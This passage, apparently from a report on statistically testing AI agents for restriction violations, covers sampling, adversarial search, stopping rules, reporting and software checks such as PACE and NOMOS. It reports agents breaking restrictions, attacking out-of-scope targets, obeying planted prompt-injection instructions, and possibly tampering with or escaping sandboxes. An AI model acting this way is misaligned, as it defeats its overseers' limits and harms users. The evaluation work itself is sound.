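### Giving risky tasks more runs

In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the tasks into groups before the test and decides how many runs each group gets. Suppose 5% of the coding agent's real tasks are risky, because they involve passwords or missing permissions, and the rest are routine. If a sample that matches this mix has 25 risky runs and all of them are clean, the upper bound on the violation rate in risky tasks is 11.3%. With 400 risky runs, all clean, the bound falls to 0.75%.

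| Risky runs | Routine runs | Bound for risky tasks | Bound for routine tasks | Bound for all use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 475 | 11.3% | 0.63% | 0.60% |
| 100 | 400 | 2.95% | 0.75% | 0.71% |
| 250 | 250 | 1.19% | 1.19% | 1.13% |
| 400 | 100 | 0.75% | 2.95% | 2.80% |

The last column gets worse because the routine tasks, which make up 95% of use, get fewer runs. With only 100 routine runs, their violation rate could be as high as 2.95%, so they could contribute 2.8 percentage points to the overall rate. A moderate shift of 75 runs to the risky tasks cuts their bound by almost three quarters and raises the overall bound only from 0.60% to 0.71%.

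If the evaluator can assume that routine tasks are no riskier than the risky ones, the overall bound is 0.6% in every row. Both groups then have the same rate in the worst case that fits the log, so all 500 runs count together. The assumption is often reasonable, but the test doesn't check it.

If violations occur, the evaluator has to weight each group's violation rate by that group's share of use. Suppose risky tasks make up 5% of use, and 8 of 400 risky runs contain a violation while none of 100 routine runs does. The raw rate is 8 in 500, or 1.6%, but the estimated rate in use is 5% of 2%, or 0.1%.

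Stratification can also make that estimate more precise. The best number of runs for a group is proportional to its share of use multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's violation rate. If earlier tests suggest rates of 5% for risky tasks and 0.05% for routine ones, the risky tasks should get about 170 of the 500 runs. The estimate is then as precise as one from about 1,380 runs divided between the groups in proportion to use.

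All of this requires the evaluator to recognise risky tasks in advance. In a long run, the obstacle that leads an agent to break a restriction may appear only after hours of work on a task that looked routine. When OpenAI replayed its employees' ordinary coding requests, for example, GPT-6 Astra broke restrictions in some turns although nobody had designed the tasks to provoke violations. If most violations begin this way, the group of tasks labelled risky will contain few of them, and moving runs to that group will make the test worse.

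### Searching for a violation

In an adversarial search, a person or another AI system keeps changing the situation until the agent violates a restriction. One success proves that a violation is possible, but it doesn't show how often violations happen in use, because the searcher chose the situation. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by varying the wrong part of the input.

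Tests built from the results of a search can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Other models had written these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI notes, it is unsurprising that the earlier models did worse.

Suppose an old and a new model each fail on 10% of possible attacks, but on unrelated ones. If an evaluator keeps only the attacks that defeated the old model, the old model will fail on all of them and the new model on 10%, although the two are equally robust. OpenAI took half of its prompts from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data. This helps show whether Astra's robustness extends beyond the attacks it trained on, but it doesn't remove the disadvantage to the older models.

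A failed search is evidence of safety only if the same search would probably have succeeded on an unsafe agent and failed on an acceptable one. Kaur gives the example of a search campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. The campaign is therefore nine times as likely to fail against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one, so a failure provides 3.17 bits of evidence. It would take about 4,400 clean trials on ordinary prompts to provide as much evidence that an agent's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Three independent failed campaigns would multiply the odds in favour of safety by 729, more than the factor of 100 required by the regulator in her example.

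A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a campaign's failure informative. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, a failure provides only 0.58 bits of evidence. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failure provides none, because it is equally likely with either kind of model. Kaur uses these invented percentages to illustrate the calculation.

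She also warns against counting the attempts within a campaign as separate trials. Suppose an expert makes 100 attempts and bases each on the agent's reaction to the last. If the expert misunderstands the agent early on, the later attempts may fail for the same reason. The 90% is also the probability that the whole campaign succeeds, so it already accounts for all 100 attempts. Counting 3.17 bits for each attempt would give a total of 317 bits, when the whole campaign provides only 3.17.

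A second trial requires restarting the whole search with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over. A budget of 500 runs would allow five campaigns of 100 attempts, which would provide 15.85 bits if they were independent. If all five used the same method and it had a blind spot, they might provide little more information than one campaign. OpenAI likewise scores each adaptive jailbreak search as a whole, so the model passes a budget of n attempts only if it withstands all n.

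The two success rates have to be measured on reference models, which also uses up runs. Suppose the campaign succeeds in 9 of 10 tries against a model known to commit violations, and in 1 of 10 against an acceptable one. The first result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 61%, and the second with one as high as 39%. With those rates, a failed campaign would multiply the odds that the tested model is acceptable by only 1.5 instead of 9. At 100 attempts each, the 20 campaigns would take 2,000 runs, four times the original budget. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build models that are known to have a dangerous ability, but almost none report how often their search methods succeed on them.

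Anthropic's specially trained version of Opus 4.8 could serve as such a reference, since it carried out the simulated attack in 38% of runs. If an acceptable model never attacked, ten independent clean runs of a new model would multiply the odds in favour of safety by about 120. This assumes that an unsafe new model would attack as often as one trained to exploit flaws in scoring. A model that recognises the test or has a subtler problem may be much harder to catch, and the same ten runs would then be much weaker evidence of safety.

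Each attempt at a long agent task may take hours, so 500 runs allow few restarts. The searcher also has to control more than the prompt, because what the agent does late in a run depends on its earlier actions and the environment's responses.

### Making rare violations common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling uses an altered version of the model or its inputs that produces violations more often, then corrects for the alteration. If the original produces an outcome x with probability p(x), and the altered version produces it with probability q(x), each violation x gets the weight p(x)/q(x). The estimated violation rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

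Suppose the original model would give a certain prohibited response once in 10,000 samples, and the altered model gives it once in 50. The response's weight is 0.0001/0.02, or 0.005. If it appears ten times in 500 samples from the altered model, the estimate is 10 × 0.005/500, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate. In practice, a model can produce too many different prohibited responses to list, but the evaluator needs the two probabilities only for those that appear.

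*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study of such methods for language models, used very small models with one to four layers. The methods had to estimate how often random inputs would make a particular word or word fragment the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 model calls.

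Importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the output, gave the best estimates. Fitting a statistical distribution to the model's internal values and extending it to the rare cases was less accurate, but it still beat ordinary sampling and doesn't require anyone to find a triggering input. Wu and Hilton also explain how to turn an adversarial search into an estimate of a rate. This method works whenever the evaluator can calculate how much more likely the search made each input, which is rarely possible when a human expert improvises the attempts.

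A retest on the same data was less favourable to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the known true probabilities, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, and this also removed estimates of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, left out the adjustment and found that importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs, because it never found a triggering input. The older method based on internal values tended to overestimate. Their own method, which moves through the model's internal values in stages, was less biased and generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, the older method did better because its errors were mostly overestimates.

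An importance-sampling estimate of zero needs to be interpreted as carefully as an ordinary clean result. Suppose 250 runs use the original agent, 250 use an altered one, and none contains a violation. The altered runs can't lower the guaranteed bound, because the alteration may not make the original agent's kind of violation more likely. The bound therefore comes only from the 250 original runs and is 1.2%, twice what 500 original runs without a violation would give. Importance sampling helps only when the altered agent produces violations.

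Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole answers. They made a model less safe by "steering" it, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal values while it writes. They mixed in the original model's probabilities so that the altered model could still produce anything the original could. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no examples of such a rare event 95% of the time.

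These experiments covered single answers from models that don't reason at length first. For exchanges with several turns, Angell and colleagues define a run's weight as the product of the ratios for all of the model's turns. These weights vary widely between long runs. Suppose each turn multiplies the weight by either 0.8 or 1.2, with equal chances. After 50 turns, 500 runs provide about as much information as 70 equally weighted runs. After 200 turns, about 2,550 runs provide only as much as one. Steering the model only at the start makes the weights less uneven, because later turns then have a ratio of 1, but it helps only if the start determines whether a violation follows.

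Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators don't have. And it may make some violations rarer. If it makes the coding agent contact outside servers more often but edit files outside the repository less often, 500 altered runs will probably show none of those edits. The estimate would be correct on average over many repeated tests, but too low in most of them.

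### Branching from promising points

Another way to see more violations is to leave the model unchanged and spend more of the budget on runs that seem likely to produce one. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause a set of unfinished answers at regular points and group them by how likely they seem to end in the unwanted behaviour. They copy answers in promising groups, drop some from crowded groups, and adjust the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate of how often the behaviour occurs is correct on average however they form the groups, but badly chosen groups make it very noisy.

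In one test, a small model continued a children's story, and the rare event was toxic text, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best grouping used the model's internal values at first and then a toxicity score, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, because early text rarely shows whether a story will become toxic. With random groups, 91% of the estimates were zero, whereas ordinary sampling with the same 14,336 samples would give zero 84% of the time.

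Liu and colleagues tested written answers, but the idea suits agents whose sandbox can be saved and copied. Suppose the coding agent commits violations only after being refused a permission. The evaluator starts 250 fresh runs, and five of them (2%) reach such a refusal. The evaluator then continues each of those five runs 50 times from the refusal, and 25 of the 250 continuations (10%) contain a violation. The estimated violation rate per fresh run is 10% of 2%, or 0.2%. At that rate, there is a 37% chance that 500 ordinary runs would contain no violation.

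The replays of Mythos 5's most serious run provided only the second of these percentages. Branching provides both, though the 10% in the example comes from only five situations, so it is very uncertain. Branching fails if the evaluator branches at the wrong points, or if the copies affect one another through a shared outside service.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Even if no task in a test is very risky, the pattern among the riskiest ones may suggest how risky the worst task in a larger set would be. Jones and colleagues base their forecasts, mentioned earlier, on this pattern. They convert each query's probability of a violation, p, to −ln(−ln p). On this scale, the worst value should rise by a constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so they can forecast it by extending a straight line.

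Suppose the worst query in 100 has a violation probability of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The natural logarithm of the probability has shrunk by a third, from −6.9 to −4.6. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be −3.1 for the worst query in 10,000 and −2.0 for the worst in 100,000, which gives forecast probabilities of 4.6% and 13%.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries about dangerous substances to forecast the worst among 90,000. They fitted a line through the ten worst queries, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, did less well because average queries are a poor guide to extreme ones. Across all test sizes, its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, more than twice as often as the first method's.

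They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option, such as avoiding a shutdown. They varied the prompts that set the model's role and tried to forecast the highest probability of the misaligned choice. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in cases where no prompt in the test had made that choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an option in a quiz may differ from taking the action in a real task.

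Forecasts can also help plan an adversarial search. Jones and colleagues predicted whether a cheaper or a more capable model would find the more effective attack on a fixed budget. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

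The method needs a probability for each query, and estimating one for long agent runs takes many runs per task. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence directly from the model, without sampling. This isn't practical for agents, because they can break a restriction through too many different sequences of actions. When Jones and colleagues sampled full answers instead, they used 10,000 queries with at least 100 answers each, or at least a million samples in all. An evaluator who spreads 500 runs evenly over 50 tasks has only 10 runs per task, so the lowest rate above zero they can observe for a task is 10%. If all 500 runs are clean, every observed rate is zero and the evaluator has no line to fit.

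Even with good estimates, the forecast applies only to more tasks from the same population. The experiments covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, all from the same source. They provide no evidence that the pattern would hold if the tools, users or model version changed.

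## What must be fixed before testing and reported afterwards?

A confidence bound assumes that the evaluator would have counted the same runs in the same way whatever the results. Suppose the coding agent has a violation rate of 1% on every kind of task, and its evaluator runs 34 tasks of each of ten kinds. There is a 3.3% chance that all 340 runs will be clean. If the evaluator may drop one kind as unrepresentative after seeing the results, the chance that all the remaining runs will be clean rises to 17%. At least 306 runs will remain, so the usual formula will then give a bound below the true rate of 1%. There may be good reasons to drop a kind of task, but the evaluator has to act on them before knowing where the violations are.

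The same applies to the definition of a violation, the unit of counting and the result that would count as a pass. Kaur recommends preregistration, which means publishing such choices before the test. A developer would state which harms it will look for, what rates the test should be able to detect, how it will sample, and what decision each result would lead to. She points out that medicine began to require preregistered trials of adequate size after drug failures such as thalidomide.

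Some researchers already fix their plans before testing. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks an agent's tool calls before they take effect. In one experiment, an AI attacker had up to 50 attempts at each of 30 cases. The researchers settled the procedure, the sample and the code before they ran even a five-case pilot.

### Patching until the test is clean

Suppose a developer tests an agent in 300 runs, finds violations, patches the agent, and repeats this until a test has no violations. An agent with a violation rate of 1% passes one such test 4.9% of the time. If the patches do nothing, it passes at least one of five tests 22% of the time. If the fifth test is the first it passes, the developer can report 300 clean runs and an upper bound of 0.99% on the violation rate. The four failed tests would typically contain about 13 violations. If the patches did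 nothing, all 1,500 runs tested the same agent, and 13 violations in 1,500 runs give an upper bound of about 1.4%.

Reusing the same tasks makes this worse. If three of 300 tasks led to violations and the patch corrects the agent's behaviour on only those three, the retest will show no violations even though the violation rate on new tasks has hardly changed. Each retest therefore needs fresh tasks. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep test material under controlled access for this reason.

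The nuclear industry met this problem in the 1990s. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses software that shuts down a reactor in an emergency. The software had to be shown, with 99% confidence, to fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes about 4,600 demands without a failure. If it failed, its makers had to repair it, and one proposal was to treat the repaired version as new and repeat the same test. This proposal ignores the failure as well as the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it sounds. Software that repeats the test often enough will eventually pass.

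Littlewood and Wright instead calculate how many more demands the software must handle after a failure, starting from a uniform prior.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

Repeating the original test is too lenient if the failure came before demand 2,033 and stricter than necessary if it came later. Littlewood and Wright prefer a requirement about future performance, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. Under that requirement, a failure on any demand, even the last, makes the next test longer than the first.

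Both calculations assume that a repair leaves the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic when the repair works, but Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that it can be too optimistic, because a repair can introduce a new fault of any size.

A developer can allow for patches that make the agent worse by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass among the attempts, with half for the first test, a quarter for the second, an eighth for the third and so on. To show a rate below 1%, the first test then needs 368 clean runs, the second 437 and the third 505. The chance that any version with a rate of 1% or more passes stays below 5%, however many attempts the developer makes.

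### What earlier clean runs are worth after a change

A new model version, prompt or sandbox configuration creates a new population of runs. Suppose the coding agent had 500 clean runs before an update and has had 100 since. The new runs alone give an upper bound of 2.95% on the violation rate. The old runs can lower that bound only if the owner assumes something about how much the update could have raised the rate.

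| Assumption about the new violation rate | Upper bound on the new rate |
|---|---|
| Unrelated to the old rate | 2.95% |
| At most ten times the old rate | 2.0% |
| At most twice the old rate | 0.85% |
| No higher than the old rate | 0.50% |

If the update can at most double the rate, each old run counts as about half a new one. The clean runs provide little evidence about which assumption is right. Assuming that the rate could at most double would have been badly wrong when Qu and Zhang removed one passage of their prompt.

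Changing the sandbox can make the old runs irrelevant. If the owner connects the coding agent to a package server, the agent gains a possible route to the outside that it didn't have in any of the 500 old runs, so those runs provide no direct evidence about whether it would misuse that route.

If a provider updates its model halfway through 500 clean runs, only 250 of them apply to the current version, and the upper bound on its violation rate is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Evaluators should record the exact model version for every run. A change of detector is easier to handle because evaluators can rescore the old logs with the new detector. They should rescore all of them, including those in which the old detector found no violation.

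### When to stop testing

The simplest rule is to fix the number of runs and the number of violations allowed before testing. For example, 473 runs with at most one violation can show that the violation rate is below 1%.

Checking the results during testing does no harm as long as every run is clean. The exact upper bound on the violation rate falls below 1% only after 299 clean runs, and an agent with a violation rate of 1% has only a 5% chance of completing that many without a violation, however often the evaluator checks.

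Extending the test in response to a violation makes the agent more likely to pass. Suppose the evaluator planned 299 runs, but extends the test to 473 after one violation and to 628 after two. Each total would be correct if chosen in advance, but together they give an agent with a violation rate of 1% three chances to pass, so it passes 9.3% of the time instead of 5%. If the evaluator can keep extending the test forever, the agent is certain to pass eventually. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) describes peeking at data to choose the sample size as a well-known form of "p-hacking".

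Littlewood and Wright's method also extends the test after each failure. This is legitimate in a Bayesian analysis, where the conclusion depends on the prior and the data but not on why the tester stopped. However, the conclusion needs a defensible prior, and the method doesn't guarantee that a bad system passes at most 1% of the time.

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, developed a test that allows a decision after every observation. The evaluator chooses an acceptable and an unacceptable rate, here 0.1% and 1%, and keeps track of how much more likely the results are at the unacceptable one:

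1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each clean run, multiply it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. After each violation, multiply it by 0.01/0.001, or 10.
3. Accept the agent if the ratio falls to 1/20, reject it if the ratio reaches 20, and otherwise do another run.

With these limits, an agent with a violation rate of 1% passes at most 5% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% fails at most 5% of the time. An agent passes after 332 clean runs, or after 587 runs if one contains a violation. It fails if a second violation occurs within the first 179 runs.

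A fixed-size test with similar error rates takes 628 runs and allows up to two violations. Wald's test takes roughly 420 runs on average if the true violation rate is 0.1%, and 240 if it is 1%. But it only distinguishes between those two chosen rates, and an agent with a rate of 0.5% would pass about 38% of the time.

Stopping early also requires the runs to come in random order. In the reactor case, the demands were easier to run in batches, one type of accident at a time. Littlewood and Wright note that the testers then have to finish all the batches, because the first failure in that order may not be the first in a random order. Evaluators who run many agents in parallel have a similar problem, because short runs finish first. If they stop once they have enough results, they will leave out the long runs, where violations may be more common.

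A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that are all correct at once with 95% probability. An ordinary interval has a 95% chance of being correct at each sample size separately, which *Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies as the key difference. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea back to at least 1967 and develops versions that allow any stopping rule and need few assumptions about the data. In its comparison, these intervals were less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

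One way to build such a sequence for violations uses the uniform prior as a calculating device:

1. Calculate the average probability of the observed results over all rates from 0% to 100%. For n clean runs, this is 1/(n + 1).
2. Divide it by the probability of the same results at a candidate rate p, which for clean runs is (1 − p)^n.
3. Exclude p if the ratio has reached 20. If p is the true rate, the chance that this ever happens is at most 5%, however long the test lasts.

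The guarantee holds whether or not the prior is realistic, but a poorly chosen prior makes the bound higher. For 500 clean runs, the method with the uniform prior gives 1.8%, three times the exact bound. An evaluator who expects few violations could instead use the exact bound while all runs are clean and freeze it at the first violation. This is also valid at every point, but the bound can't fall afterwards. If the only violation in 5,000 runs comes on run 201, the frozen bound stays at 1.5%, while the method with the uniform prior gives 0.28% after all 5,000. A test fixed at 5,000 runs in advance would give 0.095%.

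### Runs that crash or time out

Evaluators usually leave out runs that fail for technical reasons. This is harmless if the failures are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. But an agent that interferes with its sandbox may crash it, and one that keeps looking for a way around an obstacle may run out of time, so the excluded runs may be the ones with violations.

The table shows the upper bound for 500 runs when all the completed ones are clean.

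| Failed runs out of 500 | Bound if left out | Bound if counted as violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 1 | 0.60% | 0.95% |
| 5 | 0.60% | 2.1% |
| 25 | 0.63% | 6.9% |

Leaving out 25 runs barely changes the bound, so a reader who sees only the bound won't notice that they are missing. Counting them all as violations is usually too harsh, but comparing the two figures shows how much depends on what happened in those runs. Logs up to the failure can narrow the gap between the figures. If a log shows a violation before the crash, the run counts as a violation. If it doesn't, the evaluator still can't tell what the agent would have done next or whether its last action went unrecorded.

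Replacing failed runs can hide every violation. Suppose an agent tries to tamper with its sandbox in 1% of runs, and the attempt always crashes the run and erases its log. An evaluator who replaces every crashed run until 500 have completed will find no violations in those 500 runs.

For each rate, Li and colleagues record the number of events, valid runs, invalid runs and technical failures. They list in advance what counts as a technical failure, including timeouts that persist after a fixed number of retries and unrecoverable sandbox failures. If more than 5% of the runs behind a result fail, they move it out of the main table and report the causes. In the example above, 25 failures would fall just within that limit, so even a strict limit doesn't replace the second bound.

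They also disclose that they reran ten cases that had failed because of a software dependency. When no case was eligible for a measure, they write "0 eligible" instead of 0%, so that readers don't mistake a missing test for a clean result.

### What a report should contain

Developers rarely publish enough data to calculate a bound. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. That result is probably the Claude 2 card's 4 of 328 prompts, since that card was among the nine. None of the documents described how strongly the trials were correlated.

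Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each kind of harm. The first entries are the threat, the test procedure, the unit that counts as one trial, and exact counts in that unit. The next are the correlation between trials and two upper bounds, one calculated as if trials were independent and one from a model that allows for clustering. Kaur rejects putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, because that formula requires a whole number of independent trials. Further entries cover how often the procedure succeeds against models known to be unsafe and against acceptable ones, how closely the test resembles real use, and which claim the result supports.

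Most of these entries need no new measurements, according to Kaur, but the two success rates do. The template has no separate entries for excluded runs, the stopping rule, earlier failed tests or the detector's sensitivity, each of which can change a bound considerably.

A shorter report on the coding agent could include all of these. The numbers below are invented, and the bounds allow for uncertainty about the detector, as described earlier.

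| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of a violation | Any attempt to edit a file outside the repository or contact an outside server, successful or not |
| Population | The owner's bug reports from one quarter, with a named model version, prompt, set of tools and sandbox configuration |
| Unit | One complete run |
| Plan | 500 runs, fixed and published beforehand; first test of this version |
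| Counts | 0 violations in 496 completed runs, 200 of which gave the agent a reason to look outside |
| Clusters | 500 randomly drawn tasks, one run each, in one sandbox configuration |
| Sensitivity | Detector found 50 of 50 planted violations of both kinds |
| Exclusions | 2 timeouts and 2 crashes, with no violation in the partial logs |
| Upper bound | 0.80%, or 2.2% if all four excluded runs count as violations |
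| Claim | With 95% confidence, this version attempts a violation in fewer than 0.80% of such runs, if the excluded runs hid none |

If a test finds nothing, the report should still give an upper bound on the rate of the behaviour it tested for. In Kaur's example, a developer finds no harmful output in 520 prompts, but the harm might occur once in 10,000. The developer can say only that the rate is probably below one in 174. The claim about the coding agent must also use the word "attempts", because the result is evidence that the agent rarely tries to break its restrictions, not that they would stop it if it tried.

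## What changes when software enforces the restriction?

An agent can ignore an instruction, but a software-enforced limit applies whatever the agent decides. If the coding agent's prompt says "do not use the internet", its 500 clean runs are evidence that it usually obeys. If a firewall blocks every outside connection, the owner depends on the firewall instead, and those runs hardly tested it.

AISI's cyber test of July 2026 used both software limits and instructions to restrict agents. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. The agents took the unsanctioned actions on the live internet, where their conduct depended largely on their instructions. AISI saw no agent try to break the isolation, so the test doesn't show that the isolation worked.

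Clearer instructions help, but they can't block an agent from taking a forbidden action. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked out-of-scope targets in the simulation after AISI clarified its instructions.

### What engineers can prove without running the agent

A check on an agent's tool calls is ordinary code, so engineers can reason about it mathematically. Suppose a function receives the location of a file that a coding agent wants to edit and returns "allow" or "block". Formal verification can show that the function returns "block" for every location outside the repository. The proof covers locations that no agent has tried, so it needs no confidence bound.

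However, the proof covers only the function. The owner still has to check whether the written rule matches the intended one, whether every route to a file passes through the function, and whether the deployed setup is the one the engineers verified.

Software can correctly enforce a rule that misstates the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a company's written policy into rules for allowing or blocking tool calls. A language model drafts the rules, and conventional software then repairs or rejects those that could never work. In one trial, the policy told a telephone company's agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The drafted rule blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the policy allows them. The rule passed all the structural checks, but Yu, Kim and Choi found the error by replaying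 recorded conversations. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests made in successful runs.

More powerful proof methods leave a similar gap. VeriGuard, another system that Yu, Kim and Choi discuss, proves that its policy code satisfies a formal contract. Someone still has to check that the contract expresses the policy. A language model also translates the agent's data into inputs each time the code runs, and the proof doesn't cover mistakes in that translation.

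The second question, about routes, arises because the coding agent may be able to change files by running a program as well as by using its editing tool. A check on the editing tool alone would miss changes made by the program. Li and colleagues therefore limit the guarantees of PACE, their software for checking tool calls, to the routes included in its model of the system.

The PACE paper also explains why inspecting a tool in advance may not be enough. Its example is a mail tool whose code always sends whatever text the agent supplies. One version of the tool's description instructs the agent to fill in a fixed template, and another instructs it to copy a password into the message. The code is identical, so a proof about the code can't distinguish the safe version from the one that leaks the password. PACE therefore checks each call just before it takes effect.

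PACE also shows how a verified system can differ from the one tested. Li and colleagues prove their guarantees for a strict version that rechecks the final form of every call. All their experiments used a more permissive version, which can restore a blocked call or repair one without rechecking it. An AI attacker found no way past the permissive version in 30 cases, so if the cases are independent, the upper bound on its success rate in such cases is 9.5%. This bound applies only to the permissive version, which the full proof doesn't cover.

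### What NOMOS blocked and what it let through

Yu, Kim and Choi tested NOMOS on a simulated online shop, where a customer-service agent handled 114 tasks four times each, both with and without the check.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 456 | 456 |
| Calls that changed data | 611 | 582 |
| Violations among those calls | 188 (30.8%) | 40 (6.9%) |

The percentages are shares of calls, not violation rates per run. The agent made almost as many changes with the check as without it, so inactivity can't explain the fall. In a similar test with an airline's policy, the share fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, but the agent made only a third as many changes with the check.

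The agent still tried to break the shop's rules. The check blocked 208 calls across the 456 simulations, mostly because the customer hadn't confirmed a change.

The 40 remaining violations have specific causes.

| Why the violation got through | Violations |
|---|---|
| Two clauses, on where refunds go and on exchanging an item for itself, had no rule | 21 |
| The confirmation rule didn't cover the tool that changes a customer's address | 13 |
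| No rule required the agent to look up the order first | 5 |
| The running system allowed a call that its rules refused on replay | 1 |

The 13 include four later changes that relied on an approval the agent had already used for an address change. Gaps in the rules caused 39 of the 40 violations. Comparing the policy with the rules line by line could have revealed these gaps, whereas more test runs would only have produced more violations of the same kinds. In the remaining violation, the rule existed but the running system didn't apply it.

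The rules used to count violations had gaps too. Yu, Kim and Choi wrote them by hand, separately from the check's rules, and an audit showed that they missed some violations of the two clauses on refunds and exchanges. Adding rules for these clauses raised the measured share of violations from 27.7% to 30.8% without the check (19 more violations) and from 3.3% to 6.9% with it (21 more), so the check made no visible difference where it had no rule. If a clause is missing from both sets of rules, its violations are neither blocked nor counted.

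### Testing the agent and the barrier separately

If a violation requires both an attempt by the agent and a failure of the barrier, an evaluator can test the two separately. Suppose the coding agent never tries to reach the internet in 300 runs, and the evaluator tries 300 times to get past the firewall, in different ways, and fails every time.

1. At 97.5% confidence, the upper bound on the share of runs with an attempt is 1 − 0.025^(1/300), or 1.22%.
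2. At the same confidence, the upper bound on the probability that the firewall fails when challenged is also 1.22%.
3. Both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of completed violations per run, or about one in 6,700.

Reaching that bound by counting completed violations alone would take about 20,000 clean runs. The two-layer test takes 300 runs and 300 challenges.

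The calculation assumes at most one attempt per run, but agents often try again after a refusal. If a run with any attempts typically contains ten, each with an independent chance of success, the bound on the firewall failing at least once rises to 11.6%, and the joint bound rises to 0.14%. A challenge should therefore include as many attempts as an agent would make in a run.

More importantly, the second bound has to apply to the attempts the agent would actually make. The 300 clean runs contain no attempts, so they can't show what those would look like. Suppose the evaluator's challenges represent 90% of the agent's likely attempts, and the other 10% are of untested kinds. The firewall might fail against all of that 10%, so the bound on its failure rate becomes 0.9 × 1.22% + 0.1 × 100%, or 11.1%, and the joint bound rises to 0.14%. If the challenges represent none of the agent's attempts,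 the joint bound is the same as the bound on attempts.

The calculation also fails if the agent makes attempts mainly when the barrier isn't working. Suppose the firewall is accidentally off in 0.2% of runs, and the agent never tries to get past a working firewall but always uses an open connection. The rate of completed violations is then 0.2%, about 13 times the joint bound. Both tests would still come out clean 30% of the time, so the bound would be wrong far more often than the stated 5%.

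An evaluator can make the challenges more realistic by taking them from attempts other agents have made, or by instructing the tested agent to try to get out. OpenAI did something similar when it told Astra to attack the planted service in its scope test. The challenges also need updating for new models. AISI warns, according to Help Net Security, that sandboxing may become less reliable as models get better at escaping, so a bound on the barrier can become outdated even if the barrier hasn't changed.

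Yu, Kim and Choi tested both the agent and the software check in a simulated bank, where planted text instructed the agent to send money to an attacker or change the customer's password. They ran 572 combinations of a customer's task and a planted instruction with the check in place. The agent attempted the attacker's call in 240 of them, and the check blocked it every time. If the combinations were independent, those 240 attempts would put the upper bound on the check's failure rate at 1.24%.

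The 240 refusals were far from independent. There were only nine kinds of planted instruction, and for seven of them the software had to check the same thing: whether the recipient was someone the customer had named or paid before. Software that gets this check right once will usually get it right again, so most of the refusals add little evidence about other kinds of attack.

Despite the refusals, some unwanted payments went through. In 26 of the 572 combinations, the agent responded to the planted text by paying someone the customer had paid before. The rule allowed these payments, and the benchmark didn't count them as successful attacks because the money hadn't gone to the attacker. In one series of tests, these payments totalled $41,250.

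### One misconfiguration can affect every run

The two-layer calculation treats the 300 challenges as independent, but they may all have used the same sandbox. If its firewall is set up correctly, it will probably withstand them all. That result is useful if the owner deploys exactly this sandbox. But if staff set up a new sandbox for each project, the risk depends on how often they make a mistake, and 300 challenges to one sandbox provide only one observation of that.

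The table shows the bounds when the 300 challenges are spread over different numbers of separately configured sandboxes, assuming a misconfigured sandbox fails every challenge. The bound on attempts is still 1.22%.

| Sandboxes tested | Upper bound on share of sandboxes that fail | Joint bound per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 31% | 0.38% |
| 50 | 7.1% | 0.087% |
| 300 | 1.2% | 0.015% |

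With one sandbox, testing the barrier adds almost nothing to the bound on attempts.

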